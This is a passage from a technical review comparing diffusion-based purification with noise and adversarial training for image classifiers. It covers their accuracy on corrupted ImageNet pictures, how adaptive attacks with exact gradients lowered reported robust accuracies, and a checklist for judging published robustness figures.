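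Averaged DDA adds 12.75 points to the plain classifier's accuracy but only 5.29 to the trained one's. If the gains simply added up, the plain classifier's 17.87% would rise by 21.65 points from training and 12.75 from cleaning, to 52.27%. The two together reach only 44.81%, so 7.46 points overlap. Some overlap is inevitable because the trained classifier makes fewer errors for cleaning to correct. But cleaning also removes a smaller share of those errors, 9% (5.29 of 60.48 points) compared with 16% for the plain classifier (12.75 of 82.13). Many of the errors that cleaning corrects must therefore be ones that training would also correct.

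The same figures give the share of corrupted inputs at which cleaning starts to pay. If a share p of the inputs is as badly corrupted as severity 5 and the rest are clean, overall accuracy is

(1 − p) · clean accuracy + p · corrupted accuracy

With the trained classifier, averaged DDA gains 5.29 points on corrupted pictures and loses 1.40 on the rest, so it helps overall only when p, the share of corrupted pictures, is above 1.40 / (1.40 + 5.29), or about 21%. For the plain classifier the threshold is 12%, and without averaging it is 63%. Training helps overall once p is above about 1.5%. For a camera exposed to heavy snow on a few days a year, training is therefore a good choice and cleaning every picture is a poor one.

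### Which corruptions each defence handles

The averages hide a sharp division. The next table splits them by corruption, and "trained" now means DeepAugment, AugMix and DiffAug together.

| Corruption | Plain | Plain, averaged DDA | Trained | Trained, averaged DDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (mean of three kinds) | 6.2% | 45.2% | 42.6% | 55.8% |
| Defocus blur | 15.0% | 14.3% | 37.1% | 36.2% |
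| Motion blur | 13.3% | 14.2% | 40.7% | 40.5% |
| Zoom blur | 22.9% | 24.0% | 37.8% | 37.7% |
| Glass blur | 8.2% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 35.7% |
| Snow | 15.6% | 20.5% | 35.2% | 36.4% |
| Fog | 22.2% | 19.6% | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| Low contrast | 4.2% | 6.6% | 31.1% | 31.8% |
| Elastic distortion | 14.3% | 33.2% | 28.8% | 42.6% |

On noise, cleaning does slightly better than training, and the two together do much better than either alone. Most of the overlap between their gains also comes from noise. Cleaning adds 12.75 points to the plain classifier but only 5.29 after training with DeepAugment and AugMix, a drop of 7.46 points. The three noise corruptions account for about two thirds of that drop, since their contribution falls from 7.8 points to 2.7.

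None of the three training methods in the table simply adds noise to images, and purification might not keep its lead against one that does. Rusak and colleagues found that, averaged over all severities, a classifier trained on Gaussian noise scored about 58% on the noise corruptions, while one trained with AugMix scored about 40%.

Purification barely helps on defocus, motion and zoom blur. Blur removes fine detail, and a purifier has to invent that detail in a form the original classifier recognises. Nothing in DDA pushes it to sharpen the image either, because a blurred bicycle already matches its own coarse structure, and out-of-focus photographs are common enough to be plausible images under a diffusion model. A classifier trained on distorted pictures can instead learn to rely on the shapes that remain visible.

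Glass blur behaves differently because it shuffles nearby pixels to imitate frosted glass. Elastic distortion stretches and squeezes small regions. Both leave local irregularities that a denoiser can smooth out, and purifying the inputs improves even the noise-trained classifier by 10 to 14 points.

DDA fails most clearly on fog. Without averaging, it lowers the plain classifier's accuracy from 22.2% to 5.1%, and averaging restores most of the loss. Gao and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model treats foggy pictures as natural because ImageNet contains similar ones. That would explain why the model leaves the fog in place, but not the lost accuracy, which must come from other changes the model makes to the picture.

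### Stronger classifiers and a cheaper form of cleaning

Sastry and colleagues ran the same test on a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides a picture into patches and relates them to one another. They also tried another cleaning method, the DiffAug ensemble, which adds noise to several copies of the input at diffusion times up to step 450, denoises each copy once and averages the classifier's probabilities.

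| Classifier | No cleaning | DDA | Averaged DDA | DiffAug ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain | 17.87% | 28.35% | 30.62% | 27.12% |
| ResNet-50, DiffAug | 20.87% | 31.15% | 33.51% | 32.22% |
| ResNet-50, all three methods | 41.24% | 41.91% | 46.35% | 44.77% |
| ViT | 50.75% | 43.60% | 52.90% | 48.25% |
| ViT, DiffAug | 52.78% | 45.05% | 53.54% | 51.87% |

DDA without averaging lowers the ViT's accuracy by seven points on corrupted pictures and by 16 on clean ones (83.7% to 67.4%). It raises accuracy on pictures with Gaussian noise from 52% to 55%, but cuts it from 57% to 29% on low-contrast pictures. The ViT's standard training already includes blended pictures and random image operations, so cleaning could improve its accuracy less and reduce it more. With averaging, DDA raises accuracy by about two points, or by less than one after DiffAug training.

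The ensemble beats unaveraged DDA in most of these rows but never beats averaged DDA. Sastry and colleagues report that DiffAug-trained classifiers with the ensemble outperform other classifiers with averaged DDA (41.6% against 40.8%, averaged over five classifiers each), but that comparison changes both the training and the cleaning. When both methods use DiffAug-trained classifiers, averaged DDA scores higher (42.7% against 41.6%).

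The ensemble does worst on the corruptions where DDA does best. On Gaussian noise, it raises the plain ResNet-50's accuracy to 27%, while averaged DDA raises it to 45%. This is probably because severe noise exceeds the level a single denoising pass is calibrated for. At severity 5, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.38 on pixels from 0 to 1, or 0.76 on the diffusion model's scale from −1 to 1. A copy at step 150 contains noise of roughly 0.8, but the denoiser is calibrated for 0.46 and leaves much of the noise in the image. On JPEG artefacts, which are faint, the ensemble does better than averaged DDA (53% against 47%).

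Training on one-step denoised pictures also prepares a classifier for the ensemble. On clean pictures, the ensemble lowers the accuracy of the plain ResNet-50 by 4.7 points, but that of the DiffAug-trained one by only 0.9.

### Defences built for attacks

A purifier that works against small adversarial perturbations can do harm here. Gao and colleagues ran DiffPure at step 150 and DDA on the same severity-5 pictures with five classifiers, including small (T) and larger (B) versions of Swin, a transformer, and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network.

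| Classifier | No purifier | DiffPure | DDA, not averaged | Averaged DDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7% | 16.8% | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Swin-T | 33.1% | 24.8% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3% | 28.8% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| Swin-B | 40.5% | 28.9% | 38.6% | 44.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6% | 32.7% | 42.8% | 49.4% |

DiffPure lowers the accuracy of every classifier, by 1.9 points for ResNet-50 and 12.9 for ConvNeXt-B. It does not use averaging, so the fair comparison is with DDA without averaging, in the fourth column. That version of DDA is more accurate than DiffPure with every classifier, but it also lowers the accuracy of the two larger networks. Gao and colleagues found that DDA without averaging is more accurate even than DiffPure with averaging.

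One cause is that a diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from clean pictures, and fog or motion blur looks nothing like Gaussian noise. DiffPure adds enough noise to hide an attack of size 8/255 but not a white sky or a smeared outline, so the denoiser rebuilds the corruption along with the scene.

The added noise also erases detail that survived the corruption. Suppose low contrast has shrunk the difference between a tyre and the road from 1.0 to 0.1. At step 150, the picture keeps 0.89 of that difference, or 0.089, under noise of 0.46 per pixel. A spoke covering four pixels disappears, because the noise averaged over it is still 0.23. A tyre covering 400 pixels stays visible, because the noise averages 0.023. An adversarial perturbation leaves the contrast of the scene intact, so the same spoke would survive with a difference of 0.89.

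A test by Gao and colleagues shows how much detail is lost when DDA runs without guidance and only adds noise and denoises. On shot noise, ResNet-50, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T scored 19.5%, 20.2% and 21.0% without guidance, and 48.7%, 53.2% and 57.3% with it. Without guidance, the two better classifiers scored only slightly higher than ResNet-50, presumably because the images no longer contained the information they needed.

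No single guidance setting suits every corruption. With the shrinking factor D set to 2, which preserves more detail, ResNet-50 reached 50.4% on shot noise but only 9.5% on glass blur. With D = 8, it reached 40.4% on shot noise and 19.7% on glass blur. Gao and colleagues chose D = 4.

Adversarial training has a similar weakness. Rusak and colleagues found that it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted pictures from 39.2% to 29.1%, over all severities, and a ResNet-152 fell from 45.0% to 35.0%. Part of this is a general loss of accuracy, since the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified only 60.5% of clean pictures correctly, compared with about 75% for the plain one. But it did better than the plain network on some corruptions, with 53% against 45% on pixelation and 31% against 27% on glass blur.

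The ResNet-152's drop from 49.1% to 4.6% on fog and from 42.8% to 9.3% on low contrast needs another explanation. Adversarial training may have taught the network to ignore faint differences between pixels, which are what make an object visible in a foggy or low-contrast picture. This fits the numbers, but Rusak and colleagues did not test this explanation. Kireev and colleagues avoided the loss by using much smaller perturbation budgets.

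### Are the training gains real?

DeepAugment and AugMix could score well because their distortions resemble the benchmark's. AugMix leaves out operations on contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness to avoid this overlap. Rusak and colleagues point out that some may remain, because AugMix still uses posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels and looks much like JPEG compression.

ImageNet-C-bar, the usual check, contains ten corruptions dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, also at five severities. Mintun and colleagues found that robustness training did worse on them.

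A smaller gain on ImageNet-C-bar does not prove that a method was fitted to ImageNet-C, because DDA's gain also shrinks even though its diffusion model never trains on any corruption. For ResNet-50 at severity 5, averaged DDA adds 11.0 points on ImageNet-C but only 3.6 on ImageNet-C-bar (25.8% to 29.4%). Gao and colleagues report that DDA slightly lowers accuracy for Swin-T (44.2% to 43.8%) and ConvNeXt-T (47.2% to 46.3%), and DiffPure lowers it by about 15 points for each. DDA helps most against noise, so there is less for it to remove in a benchmark with a different mix of corruptions.

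Sastry and colleagues also tested both methods on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons, toys and embroidery of ImageNet objects. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 36.2% to 46.8%. Averaged DDA alone raised it to 38.2%, and adding it to the trained classifier barely changed accuracy (46.6%). None of these pictures contains a benchmark corruption, so the classifier must have learned something more general from training, perhaps to rely less on texture. This also makes the result weaker evidence about blur and snow in particular.

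Purifiers can also be trained on corruptions. *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2024) further trains Stable Diffusion, a public image generator trained on web pictures, to turn distorted ImageNet pictures back into the originals. The distortions came from PixMix, which blends a picture with fractals and other complex patterns, and from a set of transformations used in self-supervised learning. The resulting purifier, Decorruptor, makes several cleaned copies of an input picture, each in four steps, and averages the classifier's predictions for them with its prediction for the input picture itself.

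With eight copies, ResNet-50 reached 34.2% on ImageNet-C, a gain of 15.5 points, and 48.3% on ImageNet-C-bar, a gain of 22.5 points, both at severity 5. The gain on ImageNet-C-bar was probably larger partly because several of its corruptions lay a pattern over the picture, much as PixMix does. On one made of concentric waves, accuracy rose from 4% to 43%. Stable Diffusion had also been trained on billions of web pictures, including naturally blurred, noisy and compressed ones.

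Decorruptor largely fixes DDA's weakness in bad weather. Accuracy rose from 16% to 46% on snow, from 19% to 36% on fog and from 4% to 33% on low contrast. Decorruptor and averaged DDA both average about 17% over the four kinds of blur. Decorruptor raised accuracy on defocus blur from 14% to 24%, but hardly changed it on motion blur (12.4%) or glass blur (8.0%). It made no real difference on pixelation or JPEG artefacts. On ConvNeXt-B, which the purifier did not train with, it reached 49.8%, slightly above averaged DDA's 49.4%.

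Compared with Sastry's trained ResNet-50 without cleaning, Decorruptor is more accurate on snow (46% against 35%) and slightly more accurate on noise (45% against 43%). The trained model is more accurate on fog (41% against 36%) and more than twice as accurate on blur (35% against 17%), so its average is higher. The figures come from different papers, but both use ResNet-50 at severity 5, and the undefended scores differ by less than a point.

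### Scores on different scales

Many other comparisons across papers are invalid because the papers average over different severities. A plain ResNet-50 scores 39.2% over all five severities but about 18% at severity 5. AugMix scores 48.3% in the measurements of Rusak and colleagues and 26.7% in those of Sastry and colleagues, mostly because of this difference in severities. The 51.1% that Rusak's generator-trained classifier scored over all severities therefore doesn't show that it is better than training and cleaning combined, which scored 46.35%.

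Small differences between papers mean little, even at a single severity. The undefended ResNet-50 scores 17.87% in one study and 18.7% in another, while averaged DDA scores 30.62% in the first and 29.7% in the second. The first study has the lower score without a defense but the higher score after cleaning, so subtracting a constant from one study's scores would not make them match the other's.

Recent training results use still other scales. Siedel and colleagues' results from December 2025 cover only small images. Yang and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet-C but report errors relative to AlexNet's. They also started from an AugMix classifier at 72.8%, while Rusak and colleagues measured 65% for the published AugMix network. The difference between these two versions of AugMix is larger than the new method's 4.7-point improvement.

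The newer purification models from 2025 and 2026, such as ADBM and AMRM-Pure, target adversarial attacks. DiffPure's results suggest that robustness to attacks may not carry over to weather or blur. Oh and colleagues' 2024 scores are a better guide to how well purification can handle common corruptions.

None of these studies uses the same corrupted pictures, at the same severity, to compare a purifier with a classifier trained on Gaussian or generated pixel noise. The experiment would be easy, since Rusak and colleagues have released their trained networks, and it would settle whether purification keeps its small lead on sensor noise.

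## Testing both against an attacker who knows the defence

An attacker computes new perturbations for each defence, so a fixed set of pictures like ImageNet-C cannot measure robustness to attacks. Reusing perturbations computed on an undefended classifier shows only whether those perturbations still work, so the tester has to attack the complete defence to find out whether new ones would. Testers usually assume that the attacker has the code and parameters of every part but cannot predict the random numbers a purifier will draw.

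### What a sound test needs

With a purifier g in front of a classifier f, the chain rule splits the gradient that an attack follows into two factors:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), with u = g(x)

A noise-trained classifier has no purifier, so the ordinary attack works unchanged. With a purifier g, the attack's full gradient also includes J_g(x), which describes how every value in the purified picture depends on every value in the input. A diffusion purifier may evaluate its network 100 times per picture, and software normally keeps the intermediate results of every evaluation in memory to compute the gradient. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tried this on one iterative purifier in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, and the graphics processor ran out of memory after 150 steps.

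Testers approximated the gradient through the purifier in several ways. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real purifier forwards but substitutes the gradient of a simpler function, such as one that returns its input unchanged. The adjoint method solves a second equation backwards through the denoising, which saves memory but adds numerical error. The surrogate process method takes the gradient through a denoising run with fewer steps. Checkpointing gives the exact gradient. It stores only the image after each step and recomputes the rest when needed, which roughly doubles the time.

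The choice of test matters a great deal. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared several tests of DiffPure, the purifier of Nie and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Gradient used by the attack | DiffPure's robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Adjoint method, as in the original test | 71.29% |
| Surrogate process | 51.13% |
| Exact gradient, 200 steps | 45.83% |

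The defence is the same in every row. Only the quality of the attack changes.

Randomness is the next difficulty. A gradient from a single purification partly reflects the noise of that run, which will not occur again. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation, averages over N runs with different noise ξᵢ:

gradient ≈ (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(g(x, ξᵢ)), y)

The random part of an average over N runs shrinks as 1/√N, so 20 runs reduce it to about 22% of its size in a single run. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that raising N from 1 to 10 lowered DiffPure's accuracy under a 20-step attack from 69.04% to 55.96%.

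The attack also needs enough steps, which can be checked by adding more. Li and colleagues doubled their 200 steps and got 46.16%. Doubling the 20 runs per step gave 45.64%. Both changes are within the variation between repeated tests, so this attack had reached its limit, though a different kind of attack might still do better.

Finally, the tester has to state whether the attacker may resubmit a picture. Suppose an attacked picture fools the classifier in one purification out of ten. A test that purifies it once has a 10% chance of recording an error. An attacker who gets ten tries and needs one success has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of succeeding. If the defender instead purifies each submission ten times and takes the most common label, the chance of an error on one submission is below 1%. An upload form that anyone can use repeatedly needs a stricter test rule than a login system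 that locks people out.

### Why a weak test makes a defence look strong

Robust accuracy counts every failed attack as a success for the defence, even if a harmful perturbation exists and the attack merely missed it.

A purifier might round every colour value to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to the input would almost never change the output, so the gradient would be zero. A gradient attack would then have no direction to follow and would cause no loss of accuracy in the test. But the purifier can enlarge a perturbation, since raising a value from 0.549 to 0.551 moves the output from 0.5 to 0.6. An attacker who replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation would soon find such changes.

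Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. The standard reference is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). According to *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026), the attacks in that paper greatly reduced the accuracy of several purifiers, including Defense-GAN. Defense-GAN runs a long search for a code, and an attacker who cannot differentiate through that search gets a poor direction for changing the input.

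The same thing has happened repeatedly since. DISCO, a purifier that does not use diffusion, kept 47.18% accuracy under BPDA but 0% when *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* re-tested it with direct gradients. A purifier based on an energy model, a network that scores how natural a picture looks, fell from 49.8% under BPDA to 6.08% when Du and colleagues tested it with exact gradients.

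MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. That guidance is a gradient, so an attack needs second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found in *DiffBreak* that the original test had left them out and so had not computed a meaningful gradient. When they were included, accuracy fell from the published 92.67% to 25.78% if the defender took a majority vote over 128 purifications, and to 2.73% if a single failure among the 128 counted as a success for the attacker.

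### Noise-trained classifiers under attack

Rusak and colleagues attacked their ResNet-50 classifiers with two small budgets, mainly to check that noise training had not made them easier to fool.

| Classifier (ResNet-50) | Clean accuracy | Attack with ℓ2 norm 0.12 | Attack with ℓ∞ norm 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
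| Generator, 1×1 kernels | 75.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 0–255 scale, and about a thirtieth of the usual 8/255. Saving the picture as an 8-bit file would round the change away. Even so, the attack fooled the generator-trained classifier on 62% of the pictures that the classifier had recognised. The adversarially trained classifier's accuracy fell by only two percentage points, though it started 15 points lower.

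These results seem to conflict with how well the same training made the classifier tolerate noise. The generator-trained classifier withstood random noise with a median ℓ2 norm of 136.7, which is about 350 times the maximum ℓ2 norm of the ℓ∞ attack (0.001 · √150,528 ≈ 0.39).

Geometry explains most of why an attack can be so much smaller than random noise and still fool a classifier. Random noise is spread over 150,528 directions, so its typical size along any one of them is its norm divided by 388, the square root of that number. If the boundary between two classes were flat, noise with a norm of 136.7 would push a picture about 0.35 towards it. An attacker who aims straight at the boundary can achieve the same push with a norm of 0.35. For the plain classifier, which tolerated noise with a norm of 39.0, the same calculation gives 0.10, and an attack with a norm of 0.12 fooled it on nearly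 half of the pictures it had recognised.

The estimate fits the generator-trained classifier less well. An attack of 0.12, about a third of 0.35, fooled it on a third of the pictures it had recognised. It did barely better against the attack than the Gaussian-trained classifier, although it tolerated almost twice as much random noise. Training against the generator seems to have moved the boundary away more in typical directions than in the worst one. A high tolerance of random noise does not protect a classifier against an attacker who optimises the perturbation.

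Generators that take the picture as input imitate a real attack more closely. Zhao and colleagues' best classifier withstood long gradient attacks far better than one would expect from the results for pixel noise. But the more closely a generator imitates an attack on each picture, the more the method becomes adversarial training with a faster attack.

### What happened to DiffPure's score

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure, with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They tested it using adjoint gradients and AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks that is the standard test for adversarially trained classifiers.

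*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* criticised both choices. Replacing adjoint gradients with surrogate ones lowered accuracy under projected gradient descent from 74.38% to 46.84%. AutoAttack was weaker than projected gradient descent against this randomised defence, leaving accuracy at 63.60%. Later groups computed exact gradients. The table compares the results and gives the rule each test used to decide whether an image had survived the attack.

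| Test of DiffPure | Gradient | The picture survives if | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | one purification is labelled correctly | 70.64% |
| *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | Surrogate | one purification is labelled correctly | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact | one purification is labelled correctly | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | one purification is labelled correctly | 48.05% |
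| Du and colleagues | Exact | one purification is labelled correctly | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | the average prediction of 50 is correct | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | the majority label of 10 is correct | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | all 20 purifications of the final picture are correct | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | all 10 purifications are correct at every attack step | 17.19% |

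The tests used different classifier sizes, numbers of attack steps and sample sizes (256 to 512 pictures in the re-tests), so gaps of a few points mean little. Three groups got between 45.7% and 48.1% with one purification and exact gradients, so the mid-40s is a solid estimate for this rule. The much lower figures at the bottom come mainly from a stricter rule.

Better gradients still strengthen the attack under the strict rule. When any failure in ten counted, an earlier implementation of the full-gradient attack left DiffPure with 36.91% robust accuracy, and a corrected one left it with 17.19%. Kassis and colleagues traced part of the difference to small software faults in the earlier version. In one, rounding made the attack evaluate the denoiser at slightly different time steps in the forward and backward passes.

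Du and colleagues object to stopping an attack at the first failure, because one unlucky purification can make the attack look stronger than it is. With up to 100 attack steps and ten purifications at each, the defence has as many as 1,000 chances to mislabel a picture. If it mislabels that picture in only one run out of 200, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or over 99%, even though the defender's next run would nearly always label it correctly. Kassis and colleagues reply that attackers of spam filters and similar systems can keep trying. The strict rule describes a real danger for such systems, but the 17.19% should not be compared with another defence's single-run score.

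Averaging many purifications can raise or lower robust accuracy. In Du's test, averaging 50 runs instead of using one raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% but lowered robust accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75%. Averaging makes the most common answer more certain, so an attacked picture that is misclassified in most runs becomes misclassified every time. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, most attacked pictures were still classified correctly in most runs, and averaging raised robust accuracy from 70.00% to 77.65%.

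Robust accuracy on ImageNet was also lower than first reported. For a WideResNet-50-2 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, Nie and colleagues reported 44.39%, but Du and colleagues measured 34% on 100 images, and Kassis and colleagues measured 29.69% by majority vote over eight purifications. For a ResNet-50, Du and colleagues measured 22%, compared with the reported 40.93%.

Guidance by the input made DDA much better than DiffPure on sensor noise, but it is a weakness against an attacker who knows the defence. GDMP, another purifier that pulls its output towards the input, kept 24.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* and 19.53% in the single-purification test by Kassis and colleagues. Guidance can preserve the perturbation along with the picture, and it gives the attacker a second way to influence the output.

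A purifier's robustness also depends on the pictures it was trained on. When Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on photographs of food, clean accuracy still averaged 82.75%, but robust accuracy was only 7.65%. Good clean accuracy is therefore little evidence that a purifier suits the data. A model trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures reached 37.89% robust accuracy, slightly above the 35.48% of one trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

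### How much of the protection is randomness

Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of randomness by giving the attacker the exact random numbers the purifier would use. They compared two versions of DiffPure. One uses a sampler called DDIM and draws noise only before denoising. The other uses the sampler of Ho and colleagues and also draws noise at every denoising step.

When the attacker knew the noise added at the start, the DDIM version lost almost all of its robustness, while the other kept much of it until the attacker also knew the noise from the denoising steps. This suggests that the starting noise is not what removes the perturbation, since revealing it should then have affected both versions alike. Robustness collapsed in both versions once the attacker knew all the noise, and Yuezhang and Wei give the remaining accuracy as 16.8%.

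Compared with the 45.83% from Li and colleagues, 16.8% would mean that about 29 of the 46 points depend on the attacker not knowing the random numbers, though this split is rough because the two figures come from different tests. Yuezhang and Wei also find that averaging gradients does not remove this part of the robustness. The average direction differs from the best direction for any particular draw of random numbers, and the angle between them predicts how much robustness remains.

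It is debatable whether those 29 points are an illusion. An attacker who knows the noise needs a perturbation that works for that draw, while one who doesn't needs a perturbation that works for most draws, which is harder to find. If none exists within the budget, the randomness does protect the defender. But this protection depends on the random numbers staying secret, and it weakens with every resubmission. Adversarially trained classifiers don't depend on secret random numbers. Liu and colleagues observed that the loss of these classifiers rises slowly in every direction, whereas a purified classifier's loss rises steeply in a direction that the attacker has trouble finding.

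Kassis and colleagues offer a different explanation for the weakness. They prove that an attack with correct gradients also optimises the path of the denoising, so it can steer the denoiser towards outputs that the classifier mislabels. This weakens the usual argument for purification, which is that the denoiser returns natural pictures whatever it receives. The denoiser is itself a neural network, with errors that an attack can exploit. The theorem does not show how far an attack can steer the denoiser within a given budget, so the measurements are the main evidence of how vulnerable purification is.

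### Smooth changes that no norm limits

The most damaging result in *DiffBreak* uses perturbations limited by LPIPS instead of a norm. LPIPS measures the distance between two pictures using the internal features of a neural network, and it follows human judgement better than pixel differences do. Kassis and colleagues kept this distance below 0.05, a level at which earlier work had found changes hard to notice, and made the changes smooth, so that neighbouring pixels change together.

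Smooth changes survive purification, as the bicycle frame did, because noise averages out over a large area. At a diffusion time of 0.1, the noise hides a shift of 8/255 in a single pixel. If 400 neighbouring pixels share the shift, it is almost four times the averaged noise, so the denoiser keeps it as part of the scene.

Under this attack, DiffPure kept 2.73% and 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with two classifiers, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. On ImageNet it kept 0% with all three classifiers. These results are not comparable with those at 8/255, because the attacker may change individual pixels by much more. An adversarially trained classifier kept only 0.78%, so the results do not favour adversarial training either. Neither defence protected against changes that people overlook but norms do not limit.

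### Claims of recovered robustness

The most modest claim is for ADBM, which trains the diffusion model on attacked pictures. Li and colleagues tested it with exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 runs per step, against an attacker who knew everything except the random draws. It kept 47.7% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure in the same five-step configuration. Each method's results vary by about two points between tests, so the gain is probably real but small. However, Li and colleagues designed both the purifier and the attack. A later rival's comparison gives only one figure for ADBM, 70.51% under BPDA, an attack too weak to confirm the gain.

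Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, claim far more. TARO adjusts the input's pixels step by step towards a target built from two denoised versions, a coarse one u_c from heavy noise and a fine one u_f from light noise:

target = u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c)

With γ = 1.5, a pixel that is 0.50 in the coarse version and 0.60 in the fine one gets a target of 0.65. The coarse version contains less of the perturbation, and the correction restores detail. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, TARO reached 88.27% with two noise levels and 88.57% with three, which would be well above any other purifier and any adversarially trained classifier in the comparison.

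The attack behind those figures took 20 steps and replaced the gradient through TARO's many updates with a one-step approximation. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full sequence of updates, the version with two noise levels kept 71.09%, a drop of 17 points, which suggests that the first figure was inflated. A variant with an extra model trained on attacks kept 87.50% in the fuller test, and 90.10% under the smooth changes from *DiffBreak*.

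The fuller test still leaves doubts, because it covered 128 pictures and AutoAttack was the weaker attack on DiffPure. The natural next test would be projected gradient descent with many steps, many runs and exact gradients through all the updates. Wesego and Rooshenas checked that one shortcut in TARO's update was not hiding the gradient. Without the shortcut, the three-level version still kept 87.13%, but this was again under the 20-step attack. All of these results come from TARO's developers.

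PurSAMERE takes the opposite approach to randomness. Hoang and colleagues remove it, so that the attacker can know everything and there is nothing to average over. Their purifier searches near the input for a picture that a denoiser leaves almost unchanged. With D as the denoiser and ε as Gaussian noise, it minimises

R(x) = (1/σ²) · E[ ‖x − D(x + σε)‖₂² ]

The purifier minimises the worst value of R in a small neighbourhood, rather than R at a single point, to avoid narrow dips caused by the denoiser's errors. The average uses a fixed set of noise samples, which the attacker also knows. Hoang and colleagues report significant gains over earlier purifiers under these deterministic attacks.

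This is the strictest of the three threat models, and it removes the argument about lucky purifications. Gradient masking can still occur because the attacker has to differentiate through a search, as with Defense-GAN. The claim is based on Hoang and colleagues' own evaluation, so another group needs to test it too.

### Attacks that neither defence trained for

The best argument for purification is that, unlike adversarial training, it isn't tied to one norm. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with classifiers trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. They used attack budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 1 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute changes).

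| Defence (WideResNet-70-16) | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Average of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2021 | 88.54% | 64.26% | 12.06% | 32.29% | 36.20% |
| Adversarial training with generated pictures, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% | 36.06% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% | 49.1% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 53.5% |

The 2023 classifier leads ADBM by 23 points against the attack it was trained to resist, but trails it by 41 points against ℓ1 attacks. Given the classifier's age, its 70.72% is the least that adversarial training can now achieve, not a current record.

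The new budgets let the attacker concentrate the perturbation on a few pixels, though they are not larger overall. Shifting all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ1 norm of 96 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.7. An ℓ1 budget of 12 is enough to turn four black pixels white, and the classifiers were not trained on anything like that. A denoiser is more likely to treat four stray dots as noise.

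The comparison is limited in two ways. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack on the trained classifiers and projected gradient descent with averaging on the purifiers. This was reasonable because each was the stronger known attack on its target, but testers have had much less practice attacking purifiers. The table also leaves out classifiers adversarially trained on several norms at once, which would be the fairest comparison for a defender who expects varied attacks.

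Purification also looks better against attackers who cannot compute gradients. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Li and colleagues used three attacks that only query the system for answers and one that transfers perturbations from an undefended classifier. Average accuracy across the four attacks was 81.38% for the best adversarially trained classifier, 92.20% for DiffPure and 93.21% for ADBM. Part of that lead may come from randomness in the answers disrupting the search, since the attackers in this test knew nothing of the purifier. Still, these figures are closer than the white-box results to what a service that keeps its models private would face.

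### A checklist for published robustness numbers

1. Find the norm, the budget and the pixel scale. Accuracy at ℓ∞ 0.001 and at 8/255 are different quantities, and an LPIPS limit is a third.
2. Check that the gradient passes through the whole defence, including any guidance or inner search. If the only attack is BPDA or a one-step approximation, the robustness is still unknown.
3. Look for a run with twice the steps and twice the averaging. If accuracy keeps falling, the published figure is too high.
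4. For a random purifier, prefer projected gradient descent with averaging to AutoAttack alone.
5. Compare the gradient attack with attacks that use no gradients. If the cruder attack does more damage, something is masking the gradient. Accuracy should also approach zero when the budget is large enough to replace the picture.
6. Note how many purifications each picture gets, and whether one failure, an average or a majority decides. Clean accuracy should follow the same rule.
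7. Work out the sampling error, √(p(1 − p)/n). For 71% on 128 pictures it is 4 points, so the true value could easily be 8 points higher or lower.
8. Look for results on perturbations that the defence did not train on.
9. See who ran the attack. DiffPure's original figure lasted about a year before another group took 24 points off it.

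## Proving robustness with noise training or with a denoiser

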